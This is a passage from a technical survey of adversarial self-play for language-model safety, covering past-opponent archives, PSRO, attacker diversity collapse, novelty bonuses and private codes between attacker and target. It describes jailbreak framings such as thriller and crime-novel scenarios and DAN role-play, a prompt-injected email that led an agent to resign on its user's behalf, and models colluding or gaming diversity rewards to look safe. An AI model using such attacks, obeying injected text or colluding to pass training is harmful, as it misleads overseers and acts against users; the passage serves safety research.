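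Training the attacker first makes it much stronger. This training raised the 14-billion-parameter attacker's single-message success rate against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench from 33 to 79.5 per cent. A larger attacker also seems to produce a safer target. In single runs with the same 7-billion-parameter target, replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with the 14-billion-parameter one lowered attack success on HarmBench from 8.1 to 4.7 per cent. Compliance with harmless WildJailbreak prompts also fell, from 95.6 to 88.8 per cent, so some of the gain may have come from the target refusing more often in general.

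Bullwinkel and colleagues present AdvGRPO as evidence that joint training with GRPO can be stable, although Paulus and colleagues had seen strong fluctuations with it in AdvGame. Training stayed stable when Bullwinkel's team switched between the attacker and the target at every step, when they started with an untrained attacker, and when they stopped normalising each kind of reward separately. No single one of the alternation schedule, the trained attacker and the separate normalisation can therefore be the sole reason for the stability. Other differences from AdvGame, such as training small adapters instead of full models, were present in every run.

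The last timing decision is when to stop. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the version of the target saved when the attack reward first levels off. After that, they argue, neither model improves, and the target may overfit to the attacker's narrow range of attacks. The concern is justified, because their attackers mostly ended up presenting requests as scenes from thrillers and crime novels. But the attack reward can also level off while the models are oscillating, or once the attacker is too weak against the target to learn. It is safer to choose among saved versions by testing them on attacks from other sources, as long as the final test uses a different set of attacks.

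## Training against past and varied opponents

Stopping early, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do, limits how closely a target can adapt to one attacker. To train for longer, a designer can instead vary the opponents, either by training each model against saved older versions of the other or by training several attackers at once. Training against older versions is meant to prevent strategic cycling, in which a player learns to beat its latest opponent and forgets how to beat earlier ones. Unlike the gradient oscillation in the xy game, strategic cycling can occur even when every player finds the best reply to its opponent.

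### Rock-paper-scissors with a memory

In rock-paper-scissors, training each new player only to beat the latest one produces rock, paper, scissors and then rock again, so the third player loses to the first.

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player chooses the best reply to the average of all the opponent's past moves. If both players start with rock, they always make the same choice, so one record of past moves serves for both. Paper scores a point for each rock in the record and loses one for each scissors, and the other moves score in the same way. If ties go to the current move, the players choose rock once, paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times and so on, with each later run three moves longer than the one before. The table shows each move's share of the record at the end of some of these runs.

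| Moves so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 19 | 52.6% | 15.8% | 31.6% |
| 136 | 40.4% | 26.5% | 33.1% |
| 14,851 | 34.0% | 32.7% | 33.3% |

The shares approach one third each, which is the Nash equilibrium. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the shares approach an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves. This is not guaranteed in other games. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a game that is not zero-sum, with three moves for each player, in which the shares cycle forever.

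In fictitious play, only the average of the past players becomes hard to beat. After 14,851 moves of rock-paper-scissors, an opponent playing paper against that average would gain only 0.007 points a game. But the current player has chosen rock 297 times in a row, and paper beats it every time. To benefit from fictitious play, a designer has to use the whole mixture, for example by picking one of the saved players at random for each game.

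A mixture is a poor defence for a language model because an attacker can try again. In rock-paper-scissors, the one-third mixture loses a third of its games to any fixed move. An attacker with that chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts 98 per cent of the time. But a single target may be able to resist both role-play and encoded text, whereas no move in rock-paper-scissors beats both of the others. If so, training on old and new attacks together can end the cycle without a mixture.

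### From halls of fame to leagues

The simplest way to keep old opponents in training is the hall of fame, which Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced in 1997. As Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge describe it, the best member of each population joins an archive every generation, and later generations compete against the archive and current opponents.

Trapit Bansal and colleagues used a similar method in 2017 for simulated robots that wrestled and tackled each other. For each match, their program picked an opponent at random from the saved versions. A setting determined how far back it could go, anywhere from the latest version alone to the entire history. When they used only the latest version, one robot often got ahead early and the other never recovered. Older opponents therefore helped with disengagement as well as forgetting.

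Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017, also calculate how often each saved opponent should appear. Applied to an attacker and a target, the method works like this:

1. Start with one attacker and one target.
2. Play every saved attacker against every saved target, and enter the average rewards in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which each side picks one of its saved models. Calculate a mixture for each side, usually the Nash equilibrium of this small game.
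4. Train a new attacker against targets drawn from their mixture, and a new target against attackers drawn from theirs.
5. Save both new models, fill in the missing table entries and return to step 3. Stop when neither new model does better than its side's current mixture.

In rock-paper-scissors, if PSRO starts with rock, it first adds paper. Paper is the equilibrium of the game with only those two moves, so PSRO adds scissors next. The equilibrium is now one third each, and no further move can improve on it. PSRO finds this equilibrium in three rounds, while fictitious play only approaches it after thousands, but each PSRO round requires a full training run for both sides. Putting all the weight on the latest model in step 3 turns PSRO into repeated best response, and equal weights turn it into a version of fictitious play.

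In 2019, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a larger system called a league. Its main agents played against themselves and against saved versions of every agent in the league, and they played more often against opponents that tended to beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses. Main exploiters trained against the main agents, and league exploiters trained against the whole league. Exploiters didn't have to be good all-round players, and the program periodically reset them to a starting model that imitated human play so that they would start a new search for weaknesses. Saved copies of the exploiters then became opponents for the main agents.

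An exploiter is close to the kind of attacker that safety training needs. Resetting it also addresses a problem that saved opponents can't solve, because an archive contains only attacks that earlier attackers found.

### Several opponents at once

A designer can also vary the opponents by training several at once. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, a controller learns to make a simulated robot walk, hop or swim while an adversary learns to push the robot off balance. The two train in turns, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's. These controllers performed better under changes in mass and friction than controllers trained without an adversary.

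In 2020, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues found that training against a single adversary did not reliably make a controller robust, and that new adversaries could easily exploit it. They instead started several adversaries from different random weights and drew one at random for each episode. This made the controllers more robust, both to new adversaries and to changes in the physics. But domain randomisation, which varies the physics at random and needs no adversary, gave comparable robustness on the same tasks.

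One attacker can likewise train against several targets. In its early GPT-Red experiments, OpenAI used a single target, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding targets that were robust to different attacks gave the attacker an incentive to look for each target's weakness. It could look for these weaknesses because it had a tool for testing attacks on the target before submitting one.

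OpenAI also trained an attacker against nine frozen targets, then replayed the attacks the attacker had found for one target on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests the attacker learned to adapt to each target. This fits OpenAI's explanation, but OpenAI gives no figures for the single-target experiments, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

### Past opponents in language-model training

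Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied the PSRO loop to language models in *Red Teaming Game*. Both sides used a 3-billion-parameter model, the attacks ran over three messages, and the attacker's training included a measure of how varied its attacks were. Exploitability, here the total that the two sides could still gain by switching to their best replies, fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 in 15 rounds.

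The fall shows that the models moved closer to an equilibrium, but Ma and colleagues found the best replies by reinforcement learning, so a stronger attacker might gain more than 0.8. The fall also doesn't show that the saved models were necessary, since a pair trained without them might have become harder to exploit too.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training a target to carry out tasks on web pages while an attacker inserted prompt injections into the pages. The target was given made-up private details, such as passwords, and the attacker won if the target leaked any. In each episode, the target trained against an attacker drawn at random from all the saved versions, while the attacker trained only against the latest target. Wang and colleagues argue that training against older targets would reward the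 attacker for repeating tricks that no longer work.

For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the average attack success rate across several attackers was 15 per cent after training without saved attackers and 12 per cent after training with them. Against the strongest attacker, the rate fell from about 40 to 34 per cent, but the target trained with saved attackers had an advantage because it had trained with that attacker. Both targets completed about the same number of tasks.

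*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained both the attacker and the target against past opponents. The attacker hides instructions in the output of the target's tools and can revise them during a task after seeing how the target responded. A program checks whether the attack worked and whether the target completed the task. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Training | Attack success | Tasks completed safely |
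|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Target only, against fixed attack templates | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Joint, without past opponents | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Joint, with past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| Joint, with past opponents, then supervised training | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Training against past opponents lowered attack success by only 2.3 points. The averages cover three evaluation runs of the same trained models, so they don't show how much the result would change if training were repeated.

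In another comparison, Zhang and colleagues varied which side trained against past opponents and evaluated each version once. The share of tasks completed safely was 51.7 per cent when neither side did, 52.2 per cent when only the target did, 52.7 per cent when only the attacker did, and 54.1 per cent when both did. With 1,187 test cases, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so chance could explain the differences. The results neither support nor refute Wang and colleagues' argument that the attacker should not train against old targets.

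The supervised training made a much bigger difference. Two stronger models carried out the tasks while saved attackers tried to interfere. Zhang and colleagues kept the runs where a stronger model completed the task safely and trained the target to imitate them. To separate the effects, they also started from the original model and collected demonstrations under fixed attacks. The table shows attack success after training on equal amounts of data.

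| Starting model | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| After joint training | 9.0% | 0.3% |

Joint training therefore helped prepare the target and produce attackers that drew out better demonstrations. But this experiment compares trained attackers with fixed attacks, so we can't tell from it whether saving old attackers was better than using only the latest one.

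The 0.3 per cent figure also depends on allowing only one attempt per test case. When four saved attackers had two attempts each, at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0 per cent of cases. In the same test, the rate was 23.0 per cent for the original model trained on demonstrations under fixed attacks.

### How much cycling matters

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured cycling itself, which none of these prompt-injection comparisons did. It used Core War, a game in which small programs share a computer's memory and compete to crash each other. A language model proposes changes to the programs, and an evolutionary search keeps those that perform best. Each round produces a new program to beat the champions of earlier rounds.

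Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written programs. As a group, the evolved programs beat or tied 96.3 per cent of the human-written ones. But training against one fixed opponent had made them specialists, and each beat or tied only 27.9 per cent on average.

They then ran many rounds from 96 different starting programs and varied how many past champions each new program had to face. They counted a cycle whenever program A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Facing up to ten past champions instead of one reduced the number of cycles by 77 per cent.

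Yet programs trained against only the latest champion also improved against unfamiliar human-written opponents. Cycles were common in those runs but did not prevent progress, so counting cycles is no substitute for testing against unfamiliar opponents. The result may not carry over directly to safety training, because both sides in Core War have the same task, while an attacker and a target have different ones.

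OpenAI found little sign of cycling in a self-play experiment where the attacker tried to make the target break higher-priority instructions. Later versions of the attacker were nearly always better than earlier ones against every saved target. If the attacker had been forgetting old attacks and rediscovering them, some later versions should have done worse than earlier ones against old targets.

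### Whether the attacker needs to learn

If an ordinary language model already writes varied attacks, training the attacker may add little. Paulus and colleagues tested this with a version of AdvGame whose attacker was trained only to write in the required format, not to make its attacks succeed. It still produced new attacks throughout training, because language models sample their output. The table shows attack success for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

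| Test | Original model | Fixed attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 15.0% | 10.3% |

Training against the fixed attacker produced almost all of the improvement on HarmBench, 87 per cent of it on WildJailbreak and 82 per cent on DAN. General helpfulness was about the same whether the attacker was fixed or trained. Training the attacker roughly halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak, a worthwhile gain, but it mattered less than averaging the weights did in AdvGame.

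A fixed list of attacks is more limited than a fixed attacker, since the target sees only the attacks on the list. The target that Liu and colleagues trained on such a list quickly learned to respond harmlessly to almost all of those attacks, but it resisted WildJailbreak and HarmBench attacks less well than the target trained by self-play. But when both versions also trained on ordinary question-and-answer examples, DAN attacks succeeded about equally often against them, at 10.4 per cent for the list and 10.6 per cent for self-play.

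On WildJailbreak, however, the version of MAGIC trained with a frozen attacker resisted more attacks than the full method. It also refused more harmless prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

OpenAI's controlled experiments favour training the attacker over keeping it frozen. The company compared a learning attacker with two frozen ones, one of which could test attacks on the target and refine them. Targets trained against the learning attacker improved fastest on held-out tests of direct prompt injection and ended up the most robust.

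A fixed attacker is therefore a strong baseline. It also cannot collude with the target, because no update changes its behaviour, although the target can still overfit to it. If joint training doesn't beat this baseline on outside tests, a designer has little reason to accept its risks.

### A learned attacker in a commercial product

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a learned attacker that looks for weaknesses in Atlas, a browser already in public use, with an agent that can click, type and send messages for its user. OpenAI trains the attacker with reinforcement learning on complete tasks, some of which take the agent tens or hundreds of steps.

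Before committing to an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft. OpenAI does not show the agent's reasoning to outside users, so its attacker has more information than an outside attacker would.

In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

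OpenAI describes the process as a continuous loop that prioritizes attacks that defeat the current agent. This uses training efficiently, but it is close to repeated best response, where each new version is trained against the latest attacks. Unless older attacks remain in the training data or the tests, the agent could lose its resistance to them without anyone noticing. OpenAI reports no success rates in the post and writes that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

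OpenAI had used earlier versions of its GPT-Red attacker in training each of its main models since GPT-5.2. In a repeat of a public prompt-injection contest, with GPT-Red as the attacker, each new model was more robust than the last, and attack success fell below 4 per cent for GPT-5.6. The attacker was familiar, since GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 also resisted all of the contest's original human-written attacks, though the grader had wrongly counted one as a success.

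### What a population costs

Saved attackers need a manageable amount of storage. A model with 14 billion weights takes up 28 GB at 2 bytes per weight, so a hundred would need 2.8 TB. If the attackers are adapters of the size described earlier, each takes about 0.25 GB and a hundred fit in 25 GB. If an attack consists of a single message, a designer can just save the text, but attacks that respond to the target's behaviour, like those in CoER, require saving the attacker itself.

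Training against many saved opponents can take a lot of computation. With 16 saved models on each side, PSRO's table has 256 entries, one for each attacker-target pair, and each entry needs enough trial attacks to give a reliable average. Training a single attacker well can also be computationally demanding. GPT-Red used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

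A large archive also gives the target less practice against the newest attacks. If the program draws equally from a hundred saved attackers, the target meets the latest one in only 1 per cent of episodes. Many of the others may be so weak that the target always wins and learns nothing. AlphaStar addressed this by choosing opponents according to how often they won. If a designer chooses attackers in proportion to their success rates, one that succeeds half the time appears 50 times as often as one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

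Another option is to prune the archive. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge describe an evolutionary method that removes duplicates and any member that another dominates. For attackers, this would keep only those that break a target or task the others don't.

Even a well-pruned archive may not be worth its cost. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge cite a method from 2011 that has no archive and instead reduces the reward for winning too often. If x is an opponent's share of wins, relative to the best in its population, its reward is

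f(x) = 2x/v − x²/v²,

where v is between 0.5 and 1. At v = 1, more wins always earn more reward. At v = 0.5, an opponent that wins half the time earns the most, and one that always wins earns nothing. By adjusting v during training, this method produced good sorting networks and maze-solving programs with much less computation than the pruned archive needed. It addresses disengagement rather than forgetting, however, and rewarding a particular win rate invites the same exploits as the challenger's solve-rate reward.

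Training language models against past opponents has shown only a small measured benefit so far, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully tested the settings for managing the saved models. It makes sense to start by saving successful attacks as text, mixing some of them into each batch and regularly testing the target on the rest, because this approach needs the fewest resources. There is a better reason to save the attackers themselves if old attacks start working again or the attackers adapt during a task.

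## Keeping the attacker from settling on one weakness

Replaying saved attacks does little to strengthen a target if they all rely on the same trick. An attacker rewarded only for success tends to end up using very few tricks, much as a GAN's generator in mode collapse produces very few kinds of output.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write test questions, a second answer them and a classifier pick out the harmful answers. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, report that attackers trained this way by reinforcement learning wrote questions that varied too little, both in the original work and in their own experiments. They suspect this happens because training keeps reinforcing the first few attacks that work and the reward doesn't favour attacks the attacker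 hasn't tried yet.

### How two equally good exploits become unequal

Suppose an attacker has two exploits, A and B, which both work every time, and a third option, a useless message. At first it picks A 10 per cent of the time, B 5 per cent and the useless message 85 per cent. Policy-gradient training gives each option i a score, converts the scores into probabilities πᵢ, and on average changes each score by

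η × πᵢ × (rᵢ − J),

where η is the step size, rᵢ is the option's reward (1 or 0) and J is the attacker's current success rate. The factor πᵢ appears because the attacker learns only from what it tries. A's score therefore rises twice as fast as B's, although the two are equally good, and the wider gap makes the next update more lopsided still.

For small steps, the path has an exact solution. If R is A's probability divided by B's, then (R − 1)³(R + 1)/R² grows in proportion to J/(1 − J), which gives these values:

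| Attacks that succeed | A | B | A's share of the successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 5% | 67% |
| 50% | 38% | 12% | 76% |
| 90% | 79% | 11% | 88% |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 96% |

The attacker almost stops using B, even though B never failed. Training doesn't restore B, because an even split between A and B would earn no more reward than using A alone.

If attack A is slightly more reliable than attack B, a KL penalty still leaves B some probability. Under the formula for AdvGame's best policy, a 10-point advantage in success rate multiplies the reference model's odds of choosing A over B by 2.7 when the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.01. But Hong and colleagues found that a penalty strong enough to preserve variety made the attacks much less effective, because it keeps the attacker close to a reference model that may be bad at attacking.

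### Does a learning target keep the attacker varied?

Joint training should help keep the attacker's tactics varied, because when the target learns to resist one tactic, others become worth trying again. Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam's jointly trained attacker with one trained against a fixed target. They used GPT-4o to sort about 250 attacks from late in each training run into 35 tactics. Against the fixed target, 214 of 248 attacks (86.3 per cent) wrapped the request in a detailed story or context. Under self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8 per cent of attacks.

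The effective number of tactics in each mix is 2^H, where H is the mix's entropy, the sum of −p × log₂ p over the tactics' shares p. It equals n when n tactics are equally common. It was 4.6 under self-play and 1.9 against the fixed target.

Liu and colleagues credit the learning target, but two of their other results complicate that explanation. For harmless seeds alone, the effective numbers were much closer, at 4.9 and 3.3. By their measures of wording and meaning, a self-play version without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks, so a learning target was not enough by itself.

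Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the attacker's attacks become less varied in AdvGRPO even though the target was learning. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced this in three runs of a 14-billion-parameter attacker trained by GRPO. Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, converted each attack into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and averaged the distances between attacks for the same request. After 24 attacker updates, the average distance had fallen to between 61 and 63 per cent of its original value, while the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded had risen from at most 4 per cent to between 58 and 85 per cent.

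Some of the spread was lost because the attacks got longer, and long texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the attackers kept 68 to 72 per cent of their spread. In two of the runs the spread rose at first, in one case to 166 per cent, so a check in the first few updates would have missed the later loss.

A second experiment, in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), adds the missing comparison with a frozen target. The success figures in the table are measured against the untrained target, so they can be compared across columns.

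| | Joint training | Frozen target | Joint, attacker's learning rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread kept after 12 updates | 89.1% | 49.6% | 99.5% |
| Spread kept after 24 updates | 55.2% | 51.9% | 70.5% |
| Attacks that succeed after 12 updates | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Attacks that succeed after 24 updates | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

The learning target delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. The size of the delay is uncertain because each column is a single run. The first two runs had identical settings until the first target update, but their spread already differed by 16 points. The three earlier joint runs had kept only 70 to 76 per cent after 12 updates, so the 89.1 per cent looks lucky.

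Halving the attacker's learning rate seems to help mostly because the attacker had made less progress. At checkpoints where 50 to 60 per cent of attacks succeeded, the half-rate attacker had kept 71 per cent of its spread, while the ordinary jointly trained attacker had kept 87 per cent.

Tava's records fit the two-exploit example. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks on the same requests. New attacks that most resembled an earlier success also succeeded more often, by 13 to 14 percentage points over the first 12 updates, whether or not the target was learning. By the end of joint training, 83 to 88 per cent of attacks began with the same four words. Tava did not measure whether a success made similar attacks more probable, so the central step of the explanation remains untested.

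### Why the results disagree

Chance may explain part of the disagreement. Tava's automatic labels sort successful attacks into eight groups. Converting the entropy of these labels to an effective number of tactics gives about two for the first joint run late in training and about four for the third. Two runs of the same method therefore differed almost as much as Liu and colleagues' two methods did, although the labels and samples were different.

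The choice of diversity measure also matters. The third run kept a balanced mix of tactics but lost as much spread as the first, because the attacks within each tactic became more alike. Liu and colleagues' tactic count would not detect that loss. Their measure of variety in meaning compares attacks written for many different seeds, so some of the variety it finds comes from the seeds.

The set-ups also differ in ways that could matter more than the choice of algorithm, though no experiment has isolated the effect of any one difference. Liu and colleagues used 26,000 seeds, half of them harmless, while Tava reused 96 harmful requests at every update. GRPO compares attacks on the same request, so the most reliable framing scores highest each time, whereas Self-RedTeam compares each attack with the whole batch.

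The most plausible explanation is that joint training keeps attacks varied only if the target keeps up with the attacker. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker's success declined as the target improved, which left fewer successes to reinforce. Tava's target took only about 12 small training steps for every two attacker updates, and late in training 57 to 65 per cent of the attacks still worked. Joint training is therefore not a reliable source of variety when most attacks succeed.

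### What a narrow attacker leaves unprotected

A target trained against a narrow attacker gets little practice against other kinds of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this is why their targets did poorly on DAN's role-play prompts. With the 7-billion-parameter attacker, joint training cut attack success by 92 per cent on WildGuardTest and 57 per cent on HarmBench, but by only 35 per cent on DAN, from 39.3 to 25.7 per cent. With AdvGame, attack success on DAN was 10.3 per cent, so joint training can do better. But nobody has shown that AdvGame's attacker was more varied, and the methods differ in many other ways.

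Narrow attacks could also make the target refuse too much in one area. If nearly every thriller plot it sees hides a harmful request, the target can easily learn to refuse novelists. Tava checked for excess refusals with 56 ordinary requests and found at most two more than before, but ordinary requests are a weak test of whether the target refuses novelists.

### Randomness in wording is not enough

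Rewarding the attacker for less predictable wording does not necessarily keep it from settling on one weakness. A template with ten blanks and eight ways to fill each one allows more than a billion different messages, all using the same trick.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two remedies of this kind by training three attackers against a fixed GPT-4.1. The first attacker had neither remedy. The second received an entropy bonus on the first five tokens of its message, where it usually commits to a framing. The third used OPEFO, which rescales the parts of each update that raise and lower entropy so that they cancel out.

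| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final entropy per token | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording (Self-BLEU) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average distance in meaning | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO had little to correct and left the attacks almost unchanged. The entropy bonus made the attacks slightly more varied but lowered attack success by about ten points, and raising its maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacker incoherent. In the samples the researchers read, the attackers without the bonus nearly always used the familiar thriller and crime-novel framings. The attacker with the bonus also used documentaries and training courses, but it still placed the request inside a harmless-looking scenario.

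### Paying for novelty

Hong and colleagues reward the attacker for differing from its own past. They keep every attack from training in a list X, and add two bonuses to the reward for a new attack x:

- The wording bonus is −Σₙ SelfBLEU(x, n), where SelfBLEU measures how many of x's n-word sequences also appear in earlier attacks.
- The meaning bonus is −Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′)), summed over every earlier attack x′ in X, where φ is an embedding model and cos is the similarity of two embeddings.

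Each bonus has its own weight, and the objective also contains an entropy bonus and a KL penalty. Each repetition of an attack lowers its bonus slightly, so even a reliable exploit gradually becomes less rewarding than a new one. The second sum grows with the length of the list, so dividing it by the number of earlier attacks would keep the bonus from outweighing the reward for success late in training.

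When the attacker extended movie reviews to make a small model produce toxic text, the novelty bonuses made its attacks much more varied, and they worked about as often. On instruction-following tasks, the bonuses made the attacks both more varied and more effective. The targets were fixed in these experiments, so they don't show what happens when the target learns.

Comparing new attacks with past ones matters because an attacker could satisfy a bonus for variety within each batch by writing the same varied batch every time. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used a within-batch bonus, and without it the attacker collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts, including near-gibberish that repeated the words "would you". Hong and colleagues tested a version of this method, and it produced less variety than their own.

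Tava's figures give a rough idea of how large a bonus needs to be. Late in joint training, attacks with the favourite opening succeeded 62 per cent of the time and the rest 52 per cent. If a success earns a reward of 1, the less common attacks would need an extra 0.10 on average to earn as much as the favourite. The bonus should probably go only to attacks that succeed. If it is added to every attack's reward and a whole group fails, the attempts' rewards will differ only in novelty, and the update will favour the most novel failure.

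Unlike a fixed target, a jointly trained target can forget how to resist an old attack. That attack is then worth finding again, but a novelty bonus discourages the attacker from returning to it. Replaying saved attacks reintroduces the old ones, so replay works well alongside a novelty bonus.

### Choosing the goal before the attack

A designer can assign the attacker different goals instead of relying on it to vary its attacks. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first have a language model generate many attack goals, each with its own instructions and success criteria. The attacker then receives one goal at a time and earns reward only for achieving it. For example, when the goal is to extract private data, the attacker earns nothing for getting the target to give medical misinformation.

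This varies the goals but not necessarily the tactics. Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO also give the attacker a separate seed each time, but an attacker can use the same tactic on every seed, such as presenting it as a scene from a novel. Beutel and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which the attacker makes a series of attempts and gets a higher reward for those that differ from its earlier ones. They report attacks considerably more varied than those of earlier methods and still highly effective. A designer could also assign the tactic along with the goal. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest something similar, which is to train with several different instructions for the attacker, but they did not try it.

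### Sampling in proportion to reward

Another approach changes what training aims for. Seanie Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train the attacker with generative flow networks, a method that makes the probability of each attack proportional to its reward instead of concentrating on the best one. If A earns 0.6 and B earns 0.5, the attacker should choose A 55 per cent of the time and B 45 per cent. A standard loss for this is

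(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²,

where π(x) is the probability of attack x, R(x) is its reward and Z is a constant learned during training. The loss is zero when π(x) = R(x)/Z. If the attacker already writes A more often than that, the update makes A less probable even though it succeeded. Training can also reuse stored attacks, so it can restore B after the attacker has almost stopped writing it.

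Weak attacks vastly outnumber strong ones. If an attacker samples in proportion to reward, and two exploits earn 1 each while 10,000 useless messages earn 0.01 each, the exploits get only 2 per cent of the attempts. Squaring the rewards raises that to 67 per cent, but each increase in the exponent moves the attacker closer to simply maximising reward.

### Keeping an archive of attack types

*Rainbow Teaming*, which Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, stores attacks in a grid with kinds of harm on one axis and styles of attack on the other. Each cell holds the best attack found so far for that combination. The program repeatedly picks a stored attack, has a language model rewrite it to fit another cell, and keeps the new version if a judge prefers it to the attack already there. An attack competes only with others for the same cell, so a very reliable exploit can't displace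 the rest.

In joint training, the target could then practise on attacks drawn evenly from the cells. With 100 filled cells, each type would make up 1 per cent of the practice, however much the attacker favours one of them. But the grid can only preserve the types its designer listed.

### How a diversity bonus can be gamed

*DiveR-CT* (2024) makes variety part of the attacker's objective because optimising for success alone often leads to collapse. But training can satisfy a diversity score in the wrong way, as it can any other reward. The clearest demonstration comes from ensembles, which are groups of networks whose predictions are averaged. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) compared training each network on its own errors with training all of them on the error of their average prediction.

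The second method sounds better because the average is what counts in use. For squared errors,

error of the average = average individual error − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance between each network's prediction and the group's. Training on the error of the average therefore rewards diversity automatically.

Suppose the right answer is 10 and two networks both predict 9. Their average is off by 1, so its squared error is 1, and the diversity is zero. Now let one network add 5 to its prediction and the other subtract 5, so that they predict 14 and 4. Diversity rises from 0 to 25 and the average individual squared error rises from 1 to 26, but the average prediction is still 9 and its squared error is still 1. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion.

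If a designer weights the diversity term by β, shifting the two predictions by c in opposite directions gives a loss of 1 + (1 − β)c². Below β = 1, larger shifts raise the loss. At β = 1, which is ordinary joint training, the shifts don't change the loss. Above 1, the networks can lower their loss without limit by moving their predictions further apart. A similar result provably holds for a wide class of loss functions.

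They also found the effect in trained networks. On ImageNet, joint training lowered accuracy for all eight architectures they tried, by 4 to 14 percentage points. In separate tests on tabular data, they subtracted each network's constant offset, which left the group's predictions unchanged but typically removed about half the apparent diversity. Leaving out a few networks at random also hurt the jointly trained groups far more, because the remaining offsets no longer cancelled.

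An attacker's bonus could go wrong in a similar way. Several attackers rewarded for differing from one another could each adopt a fixed quirk, such as always writing verse or always writing lists, while all using the same trick. A single attacker could earn the bonus by adding irrelevant details to each message. Before training, Tava's shortest attacks were roughly a quarter further apart in embedding distance than the longest ones, so an attacker rewarded for distance could also gain just by writing less.

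The subtraction test suggests a check for language models. A separate model can restate every attack as a plain description of its method, without the style or setting, and the designer can then measure variety again. If most of the variety disappears, the bonus has been rewarding differences in style and setting rather than in method. The check should use a different embedding model from the one that sets the bonus, for the same reason that a final safety test needs a different judge.

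For a first attempt, the safest of these remedies is to assign the attacker both a goal and a tactic, because it then earns nothing extra for looking different. A small novelty bonus for successful attacks can later encourage it to look for tactics the designer didn't list. Both Tava and Bullwinkel et al. recommend trying a reward for new strategies in joint training, but neither has tested one yet.

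## Preventing private codes between the models

An attacker that opens most of its messages with the same few words, as Tava's did, also gives the target a way to recognise those messages. If both models get more reward when the target reacts to the words, training will reinforce both the attacker's use of them and the target's reaction, creating a private code. A target that relies on such a code can look safe in training and still fail with real users, whose messages don't contain it.

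### Why separate runs reach different codes

The simplest model of this is a referential game. A sender sees an object and sends a symbol, and a receiver sees only the symbol and has to pick the object. Both get a reward of 1 if the receiver is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are two equally likely objects, a square and a circle, and two symbols, A and B. The table shows the average reward for some of the possible strategies.

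| | Reads A as square, B as circle | Reads A as circle, B as square | Always picks the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sends A for square, B for circle** | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Sends B for square, A for circle** | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Always sends A** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

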